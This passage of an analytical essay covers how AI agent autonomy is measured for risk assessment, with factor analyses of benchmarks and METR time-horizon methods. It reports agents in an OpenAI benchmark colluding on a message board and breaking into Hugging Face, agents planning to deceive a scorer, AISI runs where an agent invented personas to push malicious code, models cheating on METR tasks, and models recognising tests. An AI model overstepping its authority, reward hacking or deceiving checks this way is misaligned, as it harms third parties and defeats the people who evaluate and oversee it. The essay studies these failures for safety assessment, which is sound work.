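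An agent can also stray from its goal gradually. In the technical report *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a trading simulation and then exposed them to competing goals. In some settings, other parties pressured the agent. Other settings tested whether the agent returned to its real task after having to pursue a different goal as a means to an end. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every agent drifted to some degree.

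In Arike and colleagues' explanation of drift, the agents became more inclined to continue patterns in their own history as that history grew longer. Such drift can look like a new goal, especially when an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal that has served its purpose. An agent that has bought the same kind of share fifty times may buy it again mainly for that reason. An owner could still lose a lot of money this way, but the result is evidence that the agents failed to pursue a goal steadily, and only weak evidence that they had final goals of their own. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, also concerns pressure from an agent's context.

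### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

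The trouble began earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in May needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. In late June, agents took control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the system offline, replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July.

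The next day an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym tasks ask agents to exploit a weakness that can't give them the answer. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

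The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the automated scorer would also check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the answers would have earned full marks, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the check they expected. Some assigned work to others, and the agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing each other's plans.

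On 10 July an agent looking for clues found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part, gaining control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloading four private code repositories. Many of the agents' runs ended abruptly on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

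Wijk and colleagues looked at the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
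| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it closely. The system also judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's account emphasises the search for solutions. The investigators' account is more convincing, because many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution and had worked out the answers anyway.

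The agents' reasoning also shows that they often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. The investigators scanned all the records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

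### Which claim the incident supports

The evidence is strongest for unrequested subgoals. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nearly all of them appear to have done it to pass their test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If breaking into companies had been a goal in itself, agents with easy tasks should have shown just as much interest. One of the main coordinators also appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once others had found no link to the software it was trying to replace, as expected of a subgoal that is no longer useful.

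Steady pursuit is harder to judge, because it depends on which goal the agents had. OpenAI reports that they rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Everitt and colleagues had found that most 2025 models were less than fully goal-directed, so this persistence may be a real change, though the tasks were very different. But the agents were told to use one particular weakness and instead pursued a passing score by other means, so they persisted toward a goal that was close to the assigned one but not the same.

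That gap still allows a claim about final goals. OpenAI found cases in training where agents had earned rewards for copying a hidden answer or probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. Training may therefore have given the model a lasting tendency to seek high scores at the expense of instructions. This would be a final goal of its own in the sense that nobody intended it, but not in Totschnig's sense, because the model didn't choose it. For a risk assessor, this is probably the most worrying interpretation the evidence allows, because the tendency would carry over to tasks unrelated to security.

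The help that agents gave each other is more puzzling, since it often did nothing for their own scores. Some risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One with a very large remaining budget agreed to do this when others urged it to, and called the sacrifice rational. This could suggest that the agents valued the group's success for its own sake, but there are simpler explanations. Several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and says the habit probably spread from there. Agents may also have taken requests on the board as instructions. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents solvable tasks, letting them finish, and seeing whether they still make sacrifices for strangers.

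The agents showed little sign of a hidden plan against people. They thought a great deal about deceiving the scorer and getting past automated security, but rarely about hiding from humans. An agent with a long-term aim of its own would have had good reason to hide from them. This is only moderately reassuring, because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. They also could not question the main research model, and they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

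### Ten runs in 122

A single incident, however large, doesn't show how often agents behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring a rate in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

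| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure of 8% depends on how many runs each model had. It would have been 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and about 1% if it had left Mythos 5 out. The zero for the other five models does not rule out occasional overstepping. If they overstepped in 5% of runs, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 independent runs.

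The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. Counting actions therefore overstates the number of separate decisions to break the rules, and counting runs may too.

The rate also depends on the conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access, disabled the developers' security filters and not told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so apparently impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour.

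An agent's beliefs about its surroundings may also matter. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent concluded that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, but that it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. It might have behaved differently if it had been sure they were real people, and AISI says it has not finished analysing this question.

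OpenAI's follow-up work suggests that these conditions can matter a lot. It built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it gives little assurance about the same model inside a company, with different instructions and fewer safeguards.

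### Whether "rogue" is the wrong word

Many people called the Hugging Face agents rogue, but others object that this attributes human motives to a program that was optimising for a task. Fortune (2026) reported before the independent investigation that OpenAI's models weren't explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not have considered their actions cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the tests, and as an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward.

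The objection is partly right. The evidence supports explaining the agents' behavior by their task, and there is little sign of malice or rebellion. The agents' language is also easy to over-interpret. They wrote about peers, sacrifice and fairness, and greeted the message board with capital letters and exclamation marks. Models learn to write from human text, so such words are poor evidence of human feelings. But the claim that the agents didn't understand they were doing anything improper has not held up. Wijk and colleagues found agents that described the attack as out of scope, or questioned its ethics, and went ahead. We can describe this without assuming anything about feelings. The agents stated the limit accurately, but doing so rarely changed what they did.

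The usual reply is that the harm is the same whether or not the agents had goals of their own. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to repair its systems either way. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that harm can come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing them. This reply works for deciding whether an incident is serious. It also supports the view that unrequested subgoals are enough to create risk, since neither incident required an agent to choose its own final goal.

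Whatever the behavior is called, the right response depends on its cause. If agents overstep because a task is impossible, developers can remove impossible tasks and tell agents to stop when they are stuck. If training has left a model with a general drive for high scores, it will look for shortcuts in solvable tasks too, and developers will have to change the training. In some of AISI's runs, agents overstepped even though they had a permitted solution, which suggests that better tasks alone won't be enough.

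## Whether autonomy is one trait or several

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for days without human approval, solved hard technical problems and took up subgoals nobody had given them. But they did this on computers that OpenAI ran and paid for, so the incident is little evidence that they could have kept themselves running without that support. Anyone who gives such agents a single autonomy score has to assume either that the four senses of autonomy come from one underlying trait, or that adding up a score for each is useful even if they don't.

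### A cause or a summary

Psychologists call a construct reflective if it is a hidden trait that causes the scores used to measure it, as an infection causes fever, aches and tiredness. A formative construct is an index built from the scores. For example, a cost-of-living index combines the prices of rent, food and fuel but does not cause them.

In a reflective model, each test score is:

x_i = λ_i f + e_i

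Here f is the trait, and e_i is everything particular to test i, including luck. The loading λ_i measures how strongly the score on test i depends on the trait. If the scores and the trait are standardized and the e terms are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Among systems with the same amount of the trait, the tests should not correlate.

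A formative index is a weighted sum, C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + …, and its components need not be correlated. A cost-of-living index, for example, is still valid if rent rises while fuel gets cheaper. But omitting a component changes what the index measures, so a cost-of-living index without rent measures a different quantity. Dropping one of ten questions from a vocabulary test has a smaller effect, because the test still measures the same thing with slightly more noise.

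"General autonomy" therefore has two meanings. If it is reflective, a common cause raises every kind of autonomy, so success at long programming jobs is some evidence that an agent could also keep itself running on stolen servers. If it is formative, "general" means only that the index covers many components, and a high score is not evidence about any component that nobody tested.

The reflective model fits the four senses of autonomy poorly when they are taken together, because self-direction and freedom from supervision can both change while an agent's ability stays the same. The model is more plausible for end-to-end task ability and the skills that self-sufficiency requires, since both depend on noticing that a plan has failed and finding another.

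Even strong correlations between agent tests would not prove that autonomy is a single trait. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of g, or general intelligence. Psychometric g is a statistical summary of the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychological g is a single capacity that would explain this pattern. Some psychologists accept psychometric g but reject psychological g, because tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of smaller skills. Two agent tests that both require reading error messages could correlate for that reason alone.

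### Which scores should go together

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct. It has discriminant validity if its scores agree less with those of tests of other constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if mathematics scores predict history trivia scores just as well, they are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks rather than of mathematical ability.

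Tests of self-replication have not always converged. Pan and colleagues' test and Liu and colleagues' test gave nearly opposite results for Qwen2.5-32B. Results from one model can't establish a correlation, but anyone who used one of these results to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

Deciding which scores ought to agree requires a theory. In 1955, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, meaning a set of expected relations among constructs and observable scores. A construct gets its meaning from these relations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends this approach against two rivals. The causal account requires that the construct exists and causes the scores. This is the reflective model taken literally, and Freiesleben thinks it demands too much for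 language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but little that corresponds to reasoning. The other rival requires only that the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little help in deciding what the construct is.

Freiesleben's procedure starts with a network of predicted relations between capabilities, then moves to the tests. For reasoning, he borrows a well-established theory of human abilities, which predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers then build benchmarks for narrow tasks, combine the scores into a weighted average for each capability, and check whether the correlations match the predictions. If they don't, either the tests or the theory must be wrong, and no rule determines which. He would usually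 suspect the benchmarks first.

Researchers on autonomy have no equally mature theory, but they could write down some expectations. Recovery from errors should improve as agents complete longer tasks. An agent's ability should stay the same when its owner removes an approval step. An agent's tendency to ask for help should be able to change without its ability changing. The second expectation is nearly true by definition, and it is enough to rule out treating freedom from supervision and ability as indicators of the same reflective trait.

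### What model size does to the scores

Finding a common factor in a set of scores does not reveal what the factor is. Kearns suspected that the general ability other researchers had found in language models was mostly their size. He took 4,395 openly available models and their scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The standard factor model is:

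B = LF + E

This is the earlier equation for many tests, models and traits at once. B is the table of scores, F holds each model's standing on a few hidden factors, L holds the loadings, and E holds the errors. Kearns kept the factors that were stronger than those found in random data, which left five.

One of the five accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. It had the largest loadings on 15 of the 19 puzzles, and it rose with the number of parameters, which predicted about 47% of the variation in it. Kearns then made two changes:

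B′ = L[w log n] + E

First, Kearns transformed the scores so that accuracy could follow an S-shaped curve, starting at the rate expected from guessing and levelling off near 100%. Second, he let the hidden capabilities depend on the number of parameters, with a separate strength for each capability and room for variation that size doesn't explain. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion created by size.

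Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion very well. In a version he fitted with the S-shaped curve but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. The version without size also matched the scores more closely, though including size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity. When Kearns used the full model to predict puzzles he had held back, its average error was lower than that of an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but chance could easily produce a difference that large (p = 0.637).

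A reasonable change to the statistics can turn one big factor into three, so a claim that models have "one general ability" partly reflects the method. Model size explains only part of the correlations between puzzles. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each puzzle, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models that were good for their size at one puzzle still tended to be good for their size at others.

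### One general factor in the benchmarks

Most other studies also found a large general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found one that accounted for 66% of the variance across 591 models, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples. They warned that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the figure. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), three factors fitted the scores of 29 models better than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

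*AI Cartography* (2026) formally describes two extremes. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability and no two benchmarks are correlated. In the other, one ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The evidence clearly rules out the first extreme and is much closer to the second than most people would expect from such varied tests.

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions, but an agent has to act. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used twelve benchmarks, including four of professional or agent work. One of the four covers professional tasks, one has agents work at a computer's command line, and two come from the τ-bench family of customer-service tests. Zhu had scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. In a three-factor analysis,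 the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared.

The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor by the criteria Zhu had set in advance. In these models, skill at agent work is therefore hard to distinguish statistically from skill at exams. The test was demanding for a sample of only 96 configurations and could have missed a weak second factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the four work benchmarks did group together, but the factors were strongly correlated and the estimates were imprecise.

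None of these studies measured supervision, self-sufficiency or self-direction. The general factor they found reflects ability, so at most it supports treating end-to-end task ability as part of one trait.

### What an autonomy score would add

If agent skill is mostly general ability, an assessor might learn nothing new from an autonomy score. Zhu tested a version of this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained about 77% of the variance in the hidden work benchmarks, and three factors explained about 81%. This gain was small but clear with the statistical methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average predicted better than the three factors. The eleven predictors included the other work benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well exams alone would predict the hidden one.

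*PACE* (2026) is based on the same suspicion, and proposes using a selection of cheap questions in place of expensive agent tests. Its example is SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software. This requires planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests already measure each of these skills.

So a separate autonomy score probably adds little to a ranking of models by end-to-end ability. But assessors also need to know what an agent can do, and an agent could rank first on every leaderboard and still be unable to break into a company network. A time horizon is at least measured in hours of skilled work, which an assessor can compare with the hours a particular attack would take. The unexplained fifth of the variance could also matter if it partly reflects a tendency to give up or to stop and ask for help.

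Measures of what agents are willing to do seem to overlap much less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared several agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models and found a median correlation of 0.22, well below Zhu's 0.79. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents go along with harmful requests, tended to move in the opposite direction from general capability, but this pattern nearly vanished when the analysis left out Meta's models. These benchmarks don't measure self-direction either, but if safety-related behaviour doesn't follow the general factor, an assessor has no good reason to assume that self-direction does.

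Zhu's two tests would be a sensible check on any proposed autonomy score. If a new benchmark forms its own factor, and several factors predict its scores better than a single average does, it probably measures something distinct. A benchmark that fails both tests is, in Zhu's view, another measure of general AI progress.

### Why new models may break the pattern

Different abilities may correlate across language models partly because later models tend to be better at everything, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary across children because both increase with age. In Zhu's data, release date predicted about half the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could be zero. Krakauer did the same for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the share of the first principal component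 (the weighted sum that best summarises all the scores) fell from 90% to 77%. Both analyses still found a general factor, but it seems to be weaker among models of the same age, which are the ones buyers and regulators usually have to compare.

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks:

| Models released | Number of models | Share of the first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
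| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This may be right, but as he acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish it. Another possible explanation is that the newest models differ less in general ability, which would lower the correlations between tests even if the tests and the trait had not changed. Suppose general ability has a variance of 9 among models, and each test adds its own variance of 1. Two tests then correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. If the variance in general ability is only 1 among the newest models, the same two tests correlate at 1/2, or 0.5. When Krakauer kept the older models in the sample and added new ones in order, the first component's share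 of the variance never fell below 90%, which fits this explanation.

A better reason to distrust the correlations is that developers decide what models learn. Kearns points out that a set of language models, unlike a group of schoolchildren, is not drawn from a roughly stable population. Companies choose which models to release, and they train most of them to be good at many things at once, but the next developer need not do the same. Anthropic's change to the business training of Claude Opus 4.8 may already have lowered one skill. Someone could also train a small model almost solely to break into computers and copy itself. Its general score might be mediocre, and an assessor who relied on past correlations would conclude that it was harmless.

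Safety training is also meant to break correlations between abilities. For example, a developer may want a model to be excellent at programming but bad at hacking, although the two abilities would otherwise rise together. The developer can't then use the model's programming score to judge whether the training worked.

### Combining the parts

Suppose testers score two agents by their chance of success at each of AISI's four parts of replication. One agent is excellent at every part except getting money or computing power, while the other is fairly good at all four.

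| | Uneven agent | Even agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining weights | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Starting copies on new machines | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Obtaining resources | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Staying in operation | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Minimum** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Product** | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| **Product if a person supplies the resources** | 0.73 | 0.34 |

An agent that has to replicate alone needs every part, so success at one can't make up for failure at another. Comparing the agents by their mean chance is therefore misleading, because it makes them look equally dangerous. If the four chances are independent, their product is the chance of completing the whole chain, and the even agent is more than three times as likely to succeed. If they aren't independent, the minimum still sets an upper limit, because an agent can't complete the whole chain more often than it completes the weakest part.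 The even agent would reach its limit of 0.7 if it failed every part on the same 30% of attempts.

If a criminal pays for the servers, the uneven agent becomes more likely to succeed than the even one, because it no longer needs its weakest skill. Its chance of success rises tenfold, to 0.73, while the even agent's rises only to 0.34. For this threat, an assessor should leave out whatever a person can supply and multiply the rest. An assessor who doesn't know what help an agent might get could repeat the calculation, leaving out a different part each time, and give the most weight to the highest result.

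Retries also change the agents' chances of success. If each agent can attempt each part ten times, and the attempts are independent, the uneven agent has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of obtaining resources at least once, and it almost never fails at any other part. The even agent is nearly certain to succeed.

A mean suits some cases. If the four parts were unrelated kinds of fraud, and the agent attempted each equally often, the mean would be the share of attempts that succeeded. METR's 2024 score, which adds up success rates across task lengths, similarly lets high success at one length offset low success at another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. The table illustrates this, since the same four numbers support opposite conclusions about two threats.

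### One number or a profile

People who forecast AI progress have good reasons to want a single score. Combining tests cancels some of the noise. If four tests each have a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of 0.05. A single scale also allows comparisons between models that were given different tests. Zhu describes 2025 work by Ho and colleagues that placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single score loses little information.

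The best reply is that the lost information can determine whether a threat is real. Suppose the uneven agent's successor is better at obtaining resources, so that it scores 0.9 on all four parts. The mean rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which looks like steady progress, but the chance of replicating alone jumps from 7% to 66%. Someone who forecast only the mean could get it exactly right and still not expect that jump.

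A single score also makes commitments harder to evade, because a developer who promises to act when it passes a certain value can't later point to whichever component stayed low. Any rule chosen in advance can prevent that excuse, and it doesn't have to use an average. The developer could promise to act when the product of the component scores passes 0.2 or, for threats in which people help the system, when the product of any three does.

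The case for a profile is that it shows which component of autonomy is holding an agent back, and so which improvement or outside help to watch for. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the components of composites such as "agentic capabilities". Zhu found that a single index captures most of the differences between models, but also favours reporting benchmarks separately because the index misses some structure.

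However, a profile with more components is more likely to produce a false alarm. If each of 20 components independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A company under pressure could then dismiss real alarms as false. Bean and colleagues also accept that combining several measures of the same concept can help when no single measure is adequate.

That is a good reason to average several tests of the same part, such as tests of five ways to earn money online, but not to average the parts themselves, and still less the four senses of autonomy. If an owner restored every approval step, the agent's average score would fall, but the underlying model would be just as capable. A thief who stole the weights would have no reason to keep the approvals.

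## What a set of test tasks can and cannot establish

However testers combine their scores, the result describes how a model did on certain tasks in a certain scaffold. A statement about risk describes what the model might do elsewhere, with other tools and perhaps for other people. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step between the two as a formula:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that must be true for M to support I. A single false assumption can be enough to break the link between M and I, even if the others are true. Broader conclusions require more assumptions.

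Getting from an autonomy score to a claim about risk takes five assumptions:

1. The tasks cover the situations that matter (content validity).
2. The testers' elicitation reached the model's best performance.
3. The test environment resembles the world.
4. The model did not cheat, or behave differently because it recognised a test.
5. The score predicts the harm (criterion validity).

An assessor who is 90% sure of each one, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 59% sure of all five.

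### Five tasks at the top of the scale

A test has poor content validity if it covers too little of what it is meant to measure, as a test of motorway driving would if it never left the car park. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly technical computer work, so they leave out a great deal that could matter for risk, such as persuading a bank clerk to open an account. METR conceded in 2024 that its protocol would not detect a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using a computer.

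In its defence, METR argued that the first dangerous autonomous models would probably be quite general, at least across work done on a computer. The large general factor in benchmark scores supports this for past models, though a developer could still train a model that does not fit this pattern. METR also wanted to replace its single score with separate scores for abilities such as social engineering and software development, to make gaps easier to see.

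The suite also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose an agent can do exactly half of all tasks of a given length, and always succeeds on those it can do. If testers draw five such tasks at random, the agent has a 37.5% chance of scoring either 20% or less, or 80% or more. Two equally capable agents could easily get very different scores, and the fitted curve would then give them very different horizons.

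METR replied that its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known models at the time, and that it was developing longer tasks. The suite might therefore detect a sudden leap in capability, but it couldn't measure its size. Longer tasks will be slow to make. To time one person on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for about 167 hours of skilled work, and one person's time is a poor estimate of how long the task usually takes.

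### The model's best effort

METR's 2024 protocol turned the second assumption into a procedure. Testers improve the model's instructions, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks with a computing budget of at least twice the cost of a person's labour on the task. They also read the failed runs to find failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as those caused by a fault in the task. Their results must be good enough that another team could not quickly and predictably improve on them.

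Nobody can prove that another team couldn't get much more ability out of a model. METR considers it moderately good evidence if the developer's own team works for a month without finding much more. But that team may have missed a simple trick, or general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy.

A developer may also have reasons not to try hard to bring out a model's abilities. Companies mostly train models to be helpful assistants, so a model tends to do badly at long, unaided tasks until someone works to improve its performance on them. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by making a half-hearted effort at this elicitation, without seeing the test questions or tampering with the model. METR suggested that outsiders could do the elicitation or check the developer's work.

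Assessors can allow for hidden ability by adding a margin. If a model scores 40 minutes and better tools might double that, they should treat it as an 80-minute model. The margin is a rough guess, but leaving it out assumes that the testers missed nothing. The right margin depends on the decision. A company that publishes a model's weights has to allow for years of improvements by other people, whereas one that keeps the model on its own servers can test it again when better tools appear.

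### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and often involve other agents, limited resources, changing surroundings and a need for high reliability. Even within their suite, agents did worse on "messier", less structured tasks.

Two METR studies examined how much automatic scoring overstates an agent's ability. In one, *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent passed the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions in full and found that none was usable without changes. The four that had passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of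 further work each, on average.

That was a small sample, and METR's staff were not the people who maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with both problems. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models for SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the software-repair benchmark, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. Because maintainers disagree, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading, and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

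METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The gap is therefore partly due to poor elicitation, which makes it hard to tell which of the five assumptions failed.

The gap hardly matters for some threats. The most common faults in the four passing submissions from 2025 were inadequate tests, missing documentation and untidy formatting, and only one had a fault in its core function. A maintainer will reject a change with no documentation, but an attacker can still use an undocumented program to break into a server. An assessor worried about such a program should discount the automatic score much less than an employer who expects to maintain the code for ten years.

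Tasks can also be easier in the real world than in a test. METR runs each attempt separately, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed their discoveries to one another. Testing those agents one at a time would have missed part of what they could do together.

### Three scores for one model

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model exposed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its interim submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

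The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have been able to and simply taken the quickest route. Counting the run as a success treats cheating as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but in METR's evaluation this removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a capable model. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

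The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though a capable model may find new loopholes. Testers could also change the instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

A risk assessor can learn something from a model's cheating on test tasks, because intruders also find hidden files and extract them. But most real crimes have no ready-made solution to find, so skill at finding one may not transfer. If a model extracts a program's source code instead of rewriting the program, it has shown that it can search a computer, but not that it can write the program.

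METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is a reasonable judgement, but METR's own measure of autonomy did very little to support it.

A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without breaking any rule. It could behave unusually well in response to signs that someone is watching, or recklessly in response to signs that the situation isn't real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models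 scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. That is some comfort, although a model might also recognise a test without saying so. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

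### No catastrophes to check against

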